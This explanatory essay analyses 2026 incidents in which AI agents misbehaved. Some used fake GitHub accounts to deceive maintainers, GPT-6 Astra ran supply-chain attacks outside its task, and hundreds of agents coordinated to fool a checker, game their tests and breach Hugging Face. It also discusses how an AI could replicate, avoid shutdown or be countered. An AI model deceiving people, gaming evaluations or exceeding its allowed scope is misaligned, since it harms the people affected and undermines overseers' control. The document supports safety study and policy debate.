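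It is also unclear whether the agent thought the maintainers were real. It had been given a simulated network to attack, and it may have assumed that all of GitHub was simulated too. AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. If the agent thought it was in a simulation, the episode is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it believed were real, and clearer signals about where the simulation ends might prevent a repeat. But that belief would not have protected the maintainers, who were real. Agents increasingly work in a mixture of test and live systems, so a model that lies freely whenever it believes a situation is simulated is dangerous if it is bad at recognizing real ones.

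The agents' deception was less surprising than their choice of target. A week earlier, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Most cheating of that kind affects only a score, but in July the agents deceived other people as a shortcut.

### A simulated repeat

AISI then used what it had learned to build a test, this time in a simulation with no connection to live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models, again with their hacking filters switched off. GPT-6 Astra, the newest, completed a supply-chain attack outside its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against a security review that had correctly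 identified a danger.

The researchers also tried stricter instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. This weakens the explanation that agents misbehave only because nobody has set them limits, although Help Net Security gives no rate more exact than "occasionally".

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking for permission is a good habit in an agent, but it gives no protection if a machine approves every request, and not much more if a busy person clicks "yes" without reading.

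The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated and acted differently from how it would have on the real internet. In July the weakness was the reverse, because the agents may have taken real people for simulated ones. Agents can learn a great deal about where they are running. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside a closed environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

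OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests of browsing and office work, Astra was much less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful steps such as making unauthorised transactions or circumventing controls. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary work, which these tests covered, and worse when it faces a hard hacking challenge with its filters off. AISI adds that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block such attacks in the public version. It considers it possible that the model would attempt them outside a simulation.

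### Seven hundred agents

One agent with two GitHub accounts can deceive only a limited number of people, but the breach of Hugging Face, also in July, is evidence about what large numbers of agents can do together. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written.

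OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a collection of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Most of them ran an internal research model that the company never intended to release. An estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises could not be solved by the method the instructions required, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but on 8 July one of the stuck agents found that it could leave notes where others would see them, and it asked for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were replying, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

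About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They quickly worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the exercises, but they expected an automated checker to read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They therefore put their effort into fooling the checker, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the checker worked. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI was not using such a checker, and the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

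The agents divided the work in ways that resembled human organisations. An agent that was running low on computing budget passed its notes to a newcomer with more, and the newcomer handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents sought out others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own results but give the group information. One recruiter told its target that it had nothing to lose and that its sacrifice would save hundreds, and added "please honor commit". After some trouble with impersonation, the agents introduced a way to sign their messages.

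About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at that stage joined quickly. According to the investigators, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to be useful to everyone and because they tended to help their peers. At least one agent refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes that agent's conclusion that the activity was malicious, and one reader asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

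Bengio and colleagues warned that AI systems could run as many copies and exchange information very fast. In this case, the agents used that advantage without anyone having arranged it, and as a group they achieved things that the investigators doubt even a long-running single agent could have managed. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily. The investigators did not look into this, but if it is right, training agents to collaborate can also make them easy for strangers to recruit.

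The attack provides less evidence about agents deceiving people. In the reasoning that investigators saw, agents planning to falsify the record of their work always named the automated checker as the audience, never a person. The recruiters persuaded other agents, many of them copies of the same model, and the same messages may not persuade a human software maintainer.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes a different OpenAI incident that involved people more directly. Agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. From 26 May, they made some edits under a name that looked the same as the human administrator's. Nobody knows why they did this. The incident became public only in September, although OpenAI apparently knew about it months earlier.

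The investigation of the Hugging Face attack has serious limits too. Each agent's record was so long that the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also worry that its summaries made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on the questions with the investigators. It could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important without a note in the text. The main numbers are more reliable than the stories about individual agents, because the investigators could trace almost all the messages they sampled to the agent that wrote them.

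### Moltbook

That kind of tracing was missing for Moltbook, an earlier case that many people took for a society of independent machines. The site became famous in early 2026 and was billed as a social network for AI agents. According to the site, people could register an agent but otherwise only watch. The agents asked each other whether they were conscious, and one complained that its owner used it as a timer even though it had access to the entire internet.

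Observers were fascinated, and some were alarmed, but two investigations summarised by the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo made the site look much less remarkable. *MIT Technology Review* found that people were far more involved in the conversations than it had seemed, and that many posts came from people pretending to be bots. The security company Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents the site claimed belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

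The second finding is weaker evidence than it may appear, because one person can run 88 agents that write their own posts, just as OpenAI ran tens of thousands. The number of owners shows how many people were behind the site, but we need the first finding to know that people were also writing posts. Even when a model did write a post, its owner may have told it to say something eerie about consciousness. A reader who sees only the finished post can't tell whether it came from an agent acting independently, an agent following a prompt, or a person.

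People posed as AI agents on Moltbook, which is a good reason to distrust screenshots of agents plotting. That doubt applies much less to the July incidents, because AISI and OpenAI had the agents' instructions and a record of what each agent did, and no person was choosing the agents' moves. The instructions still matter in those cases, and much of the argument since has been about them.

### The dispute over "rogue"

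Newspapers have often said that these agents went rogue. Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt, says the word unhelpfully treats software as a person, which makes for good headlines but hinders understanding. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, uses the word in the title of *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, but he prefers the term "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish exactly as worded. After reading AISI's instructions, he concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Willison, a software developer who follows AI closely, found it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets once AISI had given them internet access and turned off the filters.

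Some critics also suspect a motive behind the word. A commenter on Schneier's post wrote that talk of runaway AI helps big companies escape responsibility for the harm their software causes. The worry is fair, since we would hold a company responsible if its lorry rolled down a hill because nobody had set the brake. AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the internet, so they did not escape, although Techdirt itself lists the case among three in which agents escaped from their sandboxes.

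The loophole explanation fits the AISI incident well, but the others less well. The ExploitGym agents were told plainly that they would fail if they used any method except the intended one, and they discussed this rule at length while trying to get around it. Astra sometimes attacked after AISI had told it which parts of the environment were in scope. In the blackmail experiments, some models ignored an explicit prohibition.

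A critic can answer that training had rewarded these models more for succeeding than for obeying, so even then they did what they had been trained to do. This is probably true, and it is also what the loss-of-control argument predicts. That argument requires only that training produce something its makers did not want or foresee, even if the agent never defies its training. AISI says the behaviour was more extensive and more severe than it had anticipated. The two sides mostly agree about what happened in the tests but disagree about how to describe it.

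The harm also does not depend on the agent having a will of its own. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, everyone who installed the software would have been at risk, whether or not the model wanted to hurt them. When people say that an agent "believed" or "tried" something, they can mean simply that it wrote certain words in its reasoning and then acted to match. Defenders need to know little more than that, since it is enough to predict that the agent would create a second fake account.

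The critics have a stronger case when they argue that the evidence is limited. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in these cases shows hostility towards people or a goal that outlasted the exercise. The great majority of the cases also come from security testing, where developers and evaluators give difficult hacking tasks to models with some protections removed. Help Net Security lists two more, in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations and an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, nevertheless called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in a personal essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

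To damage a society, an agent would need a task with shortcuts that involve deceiving the public. Such tasks are easy to imagine, and most are legal. A mining company might ask an agent to win local support for a new quarry, and give it an advertising budget and a deadline. If honest arguments failed, the agent could invent people, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub, and present them as neighbours who support the quarry. This would be an influence operation that nobody had ordered, and residents might discover it before the company did. There is no documented case of this. The agents in the July test took a comparable step with one small software project, to find hidden data that had no value outside the exercise.

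## Whether such an AI could be stopped

AISI ended all its July runs within an hour of noticing strange traffic, and OpenAI shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In both cases the agents were running on computers that their testers controlled, so the testers could stop them by ending a program. It would be harder to stop an AI running on machines its developer cannot reach. Some systems might also do damage because nobody sees a reason to switch them off, even though their owners could do so at any time.

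### What an AI would need to keep running

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to calculate its answers. To run outside its developer's control, a model would need a copy of its weights on other machines and a way to keep those machines running it.

| Need | Why the AI needs it | Where this exposes the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | A leading model runs on many specialised chips | Data centres know their biggest customers and can cut off a machine |
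| Money | Somebody has to pay for the computers, unless the AI steals the use of them | Banks can freeze accounts, and victims of theft complain |
| Concealment | Owners stop programs they recognise as intruders | Messages, payments and attacks leave records, so a busier AI leaves more of them |
| Upkeep | Chips fail, software ages and access expires | People do the physical repairs, and they can ask questions or refuse |

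Some experts think the need for computing power alone would stop an AI from escaping. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says the cleverest models need massive data centres just to run, and few places in the world could host them. He considers it completely unrealistic for now that a model could copy itself freely and reappear in one country after people shut it down in another.

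Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. He thinks an AI could find computers to run on by dealing with a cloud company. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and whoever was paying might not know it was there. Both men could be right, because few places can host a leading model, but the companies among them run programs for many customers they have never met.

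Thickstun's argument will also weaken if developers keep getting the same performance out of smaller models. It is already weaker for an AI that only needs to persuade. The small, freely downloadable model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained was as persuasive as GPT-4o, and it needs far less hardware than a data centre. But a model that small would probably be bad at earning money and staying hidden, so it would need a human operator.

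If an AI did copy itself, defenders would have to deal with all the copies, which would spread much like an infectious disease. As an invented example, suppose each copy survives for an average of 100 days before somebody finds it, and gathers enough resources to make a new copy every 50 days. Each copy then makes two others on average, and the population grows. If defenders cut the average survival to 40 days, each copy makes only 0.8 others on average, and the population shrinks even if nobody ever finds all the copies at once. Defenders could therefore win by making copies short-lived and hard to produce. A few idle copies might survive for a long time, but they would do little harm while idle.

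### How close models are to copying themselves

AISI tests AI agents on some of the skills needed for self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights, in simplified, closed environments. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it said that success rates on these tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but it still thought models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in the real world.

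Arithmetic explains part of the gap between those two findings. An agent that has a 60% chance of completing each of five steps in a row will complete all five about 8% of the time. It will do better if it can retry, and worse if its first mistake gets it caught. The steps also differ in difficulty. When AISI published an early version of these tests in April 2025, models struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up copies that would keep running.

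That judgement about the real world is now a year old. In July 2026, agents got out of a sandbox, and some left each other instructions for reusing accounts. This shows more than success in a simplified test would have. But nobody has reported that any of them set up a lasting copy of its model elsewhere.

In November 2024, METR analysed the next stage, "rogue replication", in which AI agents operate without human control, acquire resources, avoid shutdown and multiply. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, they could reach the scale of millions of "human-equivalents", meaning that together they could do as much work as millions of people. METR found no decisive barrier to growth on this scale, and thought it would probably be impractical for authorities to shut down groups of well-hidden computers.

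This is an argument about what capable agents could do, and METR did not observe any agents doing it. "No decisive barrier" is also a weak finding, because many moderate barriers can together stop an agent even if no single one is decisive. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR gave a special test threshold for this threat a lower priority than measuring agents' general autonomy and ability to adapt. That was sensible, since an agent without those abilities could not survive on its own for long.

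An AI might find it easier to run without permission inside the company that built it, where its weights and the chips already are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part voluntarily. METR concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission.

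According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the supposed motive is the same pressure to finish a task that leads agents to cheat in tests, since more computing power would help them finish. METR did not think a minimal deployment could survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) warned that more robust deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. The Hugging Face attack soon afterwards partly fits this warning, since hundreds of agents organised themselves for days before OpenAI stopped them.

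### Amodei's warning about the internet

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He imagined a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face, with aims just as far from what its developers wanted. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

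The essay appeared on 12 September 2026, so the period he named runs from March to September 2027, and it is too early to judge the forecast. The forecast describes what a swarm could do if one went wrong, but gives no probability that one will. A short summary can easily lose this condition. For example, the one attached to Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, describes him as warning that swarms could take over the internet as soon as six months from now.

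Security professionals immediately disagreed about Amodei's suggestion that AI agents could take over the internet. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thinks taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She asks what "take over" would mean in practice, and Amodei provided few specifics. Greg Notch of the security company Expel compared the idea to a science-fiction plot whose author doesn't have to show how to get from the concept to reality.

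Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made the most useful objection: an AI swarm needs a model and a lot of computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run because it uses other people's hijacked devices. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company can watch what it does and cut off its access. If it uses a freely downloadable model, no company can do this, but somebody still has to pay for the computers. Lee called this dependence a leash that defenders have never had on a botnet. The swarm could escape it by stealing enough computing power to run itself, so the results on self-replication matter a great deal to this forecast.

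Others thought a smaller version of the forecast was already realistic. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. A single cybersecurity firm caused similar damage by accident in 2024, when its faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world.

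Amodei also takes the Hugging Face attack as evidence of what swarms are like, but critics think it is better evidence about OpenAI's precautions. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack a case of negligence. They are probably right, but negligence is a common cause of accidents, and forecasts for the next year have to allow for more of it. Schools, hospitals and waterworks can take years to patch their software, while a company like Google needs far less time.

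I think a takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 is unlikely, but a costly attack on widely used software is quite possible. Even the damage Amodei describes would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a loss of $300 billion would be less than 0.3% of one year's output. He expects the possible damage to grow after September 2027 if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

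His remedy is mostly prevention. He asked AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they can check how a company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. He also wanted companies in democracies, and then governments around the world, to coordinate on slowing down. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might carry on.

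### The drastic options

If prevention failed, a government might have to act against an AI that had already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed three ways of doing so for RAND, an American research organisation. He considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might take quickly and alone. He also assumed that the AI could affect the physical world and keep running without people to maintain it.

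The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Nobody below would feel the blast, but each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. Each explosion would produce a pulse near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

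Even then, the pulse might not disable the computers running the AI. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be better shielded than most buildings. The power grid is more exposed, so people could lose the electricity, computers and telephones they needed to fight the AI while well-protected machines kept running. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back.

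Shutting down the internet seems milder, but it can't be done from one place. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the internet's address directory. If all those servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, which would cut off ordinary users but perhaps not a capable AI. More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables carry traffic between networks. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most of that traffic, but some would still get through by other routes.

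A shutdown would also stop payments, damage public services and make it harder for people to coordinate their response. At best it would contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have an advantage if it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. But it might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, and its makers could then lose control of it too. Nobody has built either tool for this purpose.

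Vermeer concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. This conclusion is sound for the worst case, but it applies much less to an AI that has reached a dozen data centres, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting a building's power. He thinks these would be better wherever the targets are known.

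A government also has to know what it is fighting before it can choose any of these measures. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack was a key need, because the right response to other countries depended on it. A persuasion campaign would be harder to attribute than a cyberattack, and officials might not agree that one was happening.

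### Defences against the influence itself

Shutting down an AI also requires someone in control of it to want it off. OpenAI had complete control over GPT-4o, yet it restored the model within days of withdrawing it because users missed it. A society that relies on a harmful AI might also keep it running, so it matters whether people can weaken the AI's influence while it stays online.

**Finding coordinated accounts.** Platforms look mainly at what accounts do together. If 200 accounts were created in the same week, post at the same moments and keep sharing each other's links, software can detect the pattern even when each account looks normal. This catches crude botnets, but it may miss a swarm of accounts that behave differently from one another, or a campaign in private messages.

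Detection is also limited by the risk of flagging real users. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of real users would flag 90,000 fakes and almost a million real people. The platform can't ban them all, so it requires stronger evidence before flagging an account and misses more fakes. Real campaigners are especially hard to distinguish from coordinated fakes because they also post the same message on the same day.

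So far, fake accounts have drawn only a tiny share of views, which has helped detection. When one finds an audience, a fast response matters most, but X didn't act against the accounts spreading the Talarico video until late the next day.

To let websites check that an account belongs to a person, a government office or a company could verify each person once and issue them a single digital credential. The holder could use cryptography to prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing their name. The website could allow one account per credential, so an operator who wanted 10,000 accounts would need credentials from 10,000 people.

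Requiring a credential that proves a person stands behind each account would make a large swarm much more expensive, and any of the people involved might talk. But those people could still let an AI write every post. People could also sell or lend their credentials, and an AI that can pay people for other work could pay for these too. The drawbacks for honest users are considerable. Anyone without the right documents could be unable to post, and whoever issued the credentials could silence people by refusing them.

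**Marking where content came from.** A camera or an image generator can attach a signed record to a file, showing which device or program made it and how people edited it later. If someone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. But many websites remove these records when users upload files, and screenshots don't carry them.

A watermark is part of the content. In one method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each point, and the model slightly favours one half. In ordinary writing, about 100 of every 200 words should come from the favoured half. If 140 do, the odds of that happening by chance are roughly one in 100 million, so whoever holds the key can be confident that the model wrote the passage. The method needs a reasonably long text, and heavy rewriting weakens the pattern. It also needs the developer to cooperate, and somebody running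 a freely downloadable model has no reason to add a watermark.

Readers therefore can't conclude anything from a missing mark. Even when a mark is present, it doesn't show whether a claim is true. Knowing that the source is an AI may not protect readers much either, since participants in the first conspiracy experiments knew this and the AI still changed their minds.

**Human review.** A company can require a person to approve each message or payment before an agent sends it. Review worked on GitHub because a suspicious maintainer had time to look closely at the malicious code, and refused it. But if an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, one reviewer would need more than eight hours, and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Companies can require approval only for risky actions, but someone must then decide which actions are risky, and an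 influence campaign could consist entirely of messages that look harmless individually.

**Defensive AI.** AI can read text as fast as other software writes it, so it can be used to monitor agents and search for coordinated accounts. It can also answer false claims, as it did in the conspiracy experiments, but only for people willing to listen. A monitor built on the same kind of model as the attacker may share its blind spots, which was a risk in the Hugging Face investigation.

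Asking an AI to protect the public from bad ideas is also politically dangerous, because a government could use the same AI to spread falsehoods of its own. The safest defense is probably to train widely used models to refuse instructions to promote falsehoods, as GPT-5.2 usually did in the conspiracy tests.

These defences would work better together than alone. Credentials limit the number of accounts, so detectors have fewer to examine and human reviewers have more time for each suspicious case. None of these defences does much about a popular chatbot that misleads its willing users, because there is no fake account to find and everyone already knows the words come from a chatbot. Laws come closer to addressing that problem.

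### What the law requires in December 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

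The ban covers harmful effects as well as harmful objectives, so a company might break it without planning to hurt anyone. But a regulator would have to show that a chatbot manipulated people, that they would otherwise have decided differently, and that significant harm followed or was likely. A regulator might be able to show this for one user whom a chatbot talked out of seeking medical help, but it would be very hard to show for ten million users who each came to trust the courts slightly less.

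The Act's disclosure rules began to apply in August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Makers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect, although an amendment in July gave products already on the market more time. Organisations must disclose any deepfakes they publish. They must also disclose AI-written text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Propagandists such as Storm-1516 will not comply with these rules, though honest companies mostly will.

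China has concentrated on emotional dependence. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to chatbots that imitate a human personality and form emotional relationships with users. Providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, respond to signs of dependence or crisis, and give children extra protection. A December 2025 draft included a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

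These rules address the spiral of attachment more directly than the EU's do, but rules of this kind don't protect users from manipulation by the state. China also requires AI services to keep their content in line with official ideology, which allows the government to shape what companies' chatbots tell users.

In the United States, individual states have taken much of the action. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after, that they are not talking to a person. California's law followed in January 2026. It requires a similar procedure, and a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must also remind the child every three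 hours to take a break. California's law also lets people harmed by a violation sue, which gives companies a reason to comply even when regulators don't have time to act.

These state laws address the kind of harm seen in the delusional chat logs, and their suicide procedures may well save lives. The reminders are less likely to help, since users in the spiral communities already knew they were talking to an AI.

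Since 2019, California law has also forbidden people to use a bot to influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot. The law covers the kind of deception a swarm would use, but investigators first have to find the operator, and many operators live abroad.

Most of these laws protect a particular user from a particular chatbot, so they would probably miss a small effect spread over an enormous number of people.

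### What the companies count as catastrophic

Some AI companies have written frameworks that list the most dangerous abilities a model could develop and the safeguards it would then need. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions within five months of each other about whether to include persuasion.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. A model would reach the highest risk level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. GPT-4o only just reached the medium level in 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026, still assessed those three.

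OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its new criteria. To meet them, a danger must be able to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning with its products, training its models to behave well and investigating influence operations.

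These measures are useful. OpenAI's investigators caught the Iranian operatives behind the invented journalists. But under the criteria, gradual damage to a society will almost certainly not count, however large, unless someone can show in advance that it would be permanent. Banning an activity after release is also a weaker commitment than testing whether a model is too persuasive to release.

Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025 to cover models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and called its approach to the problem exploratory. It was still working with the category in 2026, when it published the controlled experiments that it warned might not predict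 real-world behaviour.

That warning shows the difficulty with Google DeepMind's choice. A threshold is useful only if a test can show when a model has crossed it, and researchers cannot ethically test whether a model could push people into disaster. OpenAI's decision avoids this problem, but the contest with debaters has since shown that researchers can measure at least part of AI's persuasive power. Google DeepMind's choice seems better to me, even with an imperfect test, because a company that keeps measuring is more likely to notice a sudden jump in that power.

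European rules have narrowed the difference. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both companies signed it, so OpenAI has agreed to assess harmful manipulation for European regulators even though it removed that risk from its own list.

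## How social damage could lead to a sudden catastrophe

Fake neighbours and flattering chatbots could cause an existential catastrophe only by setting off something else. The quickest candidates are a war between nuclear powers, an attack by people an AI has recruited, and an irreversible seizure of power.

### What it would take to kill everyone

Vermeer, who assessed the drastic options for fighting a rogue AI, also led the RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try.

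| Threat | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle to extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for an AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Engineered diseases | The team could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves and survive |
| Extremely potent greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Somebody would have to hide production on an industrial scale |

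Extinction is a very demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the planet.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the goal of doing so, control over the physical systems used to kill people, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and a way to keep going without people. The last two conflict because an AI that relies on people for physical work loses its workers as they die, including those who run the power stations. So an AI that causes harm mainly through people is badly placed to kill everyone, unless it has capable robots by then.

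Vermeer adds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. If he is right, chatbots that feed people's delusions will not accidentally cause human extinction, however many users they have, though they could make a society less able to prevent it.

RAND's question was narrow. The team did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and a permanent tyranny would not have counted either.

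### A war that starts with a deception

A deception could start a nuclear war if false evidence of a threat reached a leader, the leader believed it and ordered a strike, and the other side struck back. The war would destroy humanity's future only if it killed everyone or permanently ruined the survivors' prospects.

RAND's study distinguishes two kinds of deception, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. "Soft" deception uses messages about an adversary to convince leaders that a nuclear strike is necessary. "Hard" deception uses manipulated technical data or signals, such as a false warning of incoming missiles.

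Soft deception has fooled senior officials without any help from AI. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, took seriously a fake news story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the incident did not escalate. A more harmful deception preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the American secretary of state presented the claim to the United Nations as fact. The American government was already inclined towards war, which probably made the story easier to believe.

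The closest historical test of hard deception was an accidental false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. An article on RAND's research, published by the World Economic Forum (2018), warned that even without killer robots, computers might lead people into devastating decisions of this kind.

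It is hard to say how close the world came to war that night. If Petrov had passed on the warning, his superiors would still have had to believe it and decide to launch, and ground radar showed nothing. But his reasoning would work less well against someone trying to fool him, because a deceiver who knew what a first strike should look like would fake more than five missiles. To pass a check against the radar, the deceiver would also have to break into separate military systems and make them show the same attack, which is mostly a matter of hacking, with little role for persuasion.

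*Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, outlines six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will not let an AI decide when to launch, because adversaries could manipulate its inputs and developers have no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents also agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to expect a person to make the decision, but false information could still mislead that person.

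RAND researchers who examined six ways AI could cause a major war concluded that none was likely to trigger one directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. This is reassuring about deception that only makes a leader distrust a rival, since that leader still expects a nuclear reply to any attack. Deterrence helps less if a leader thinks the missiles are already on their way.

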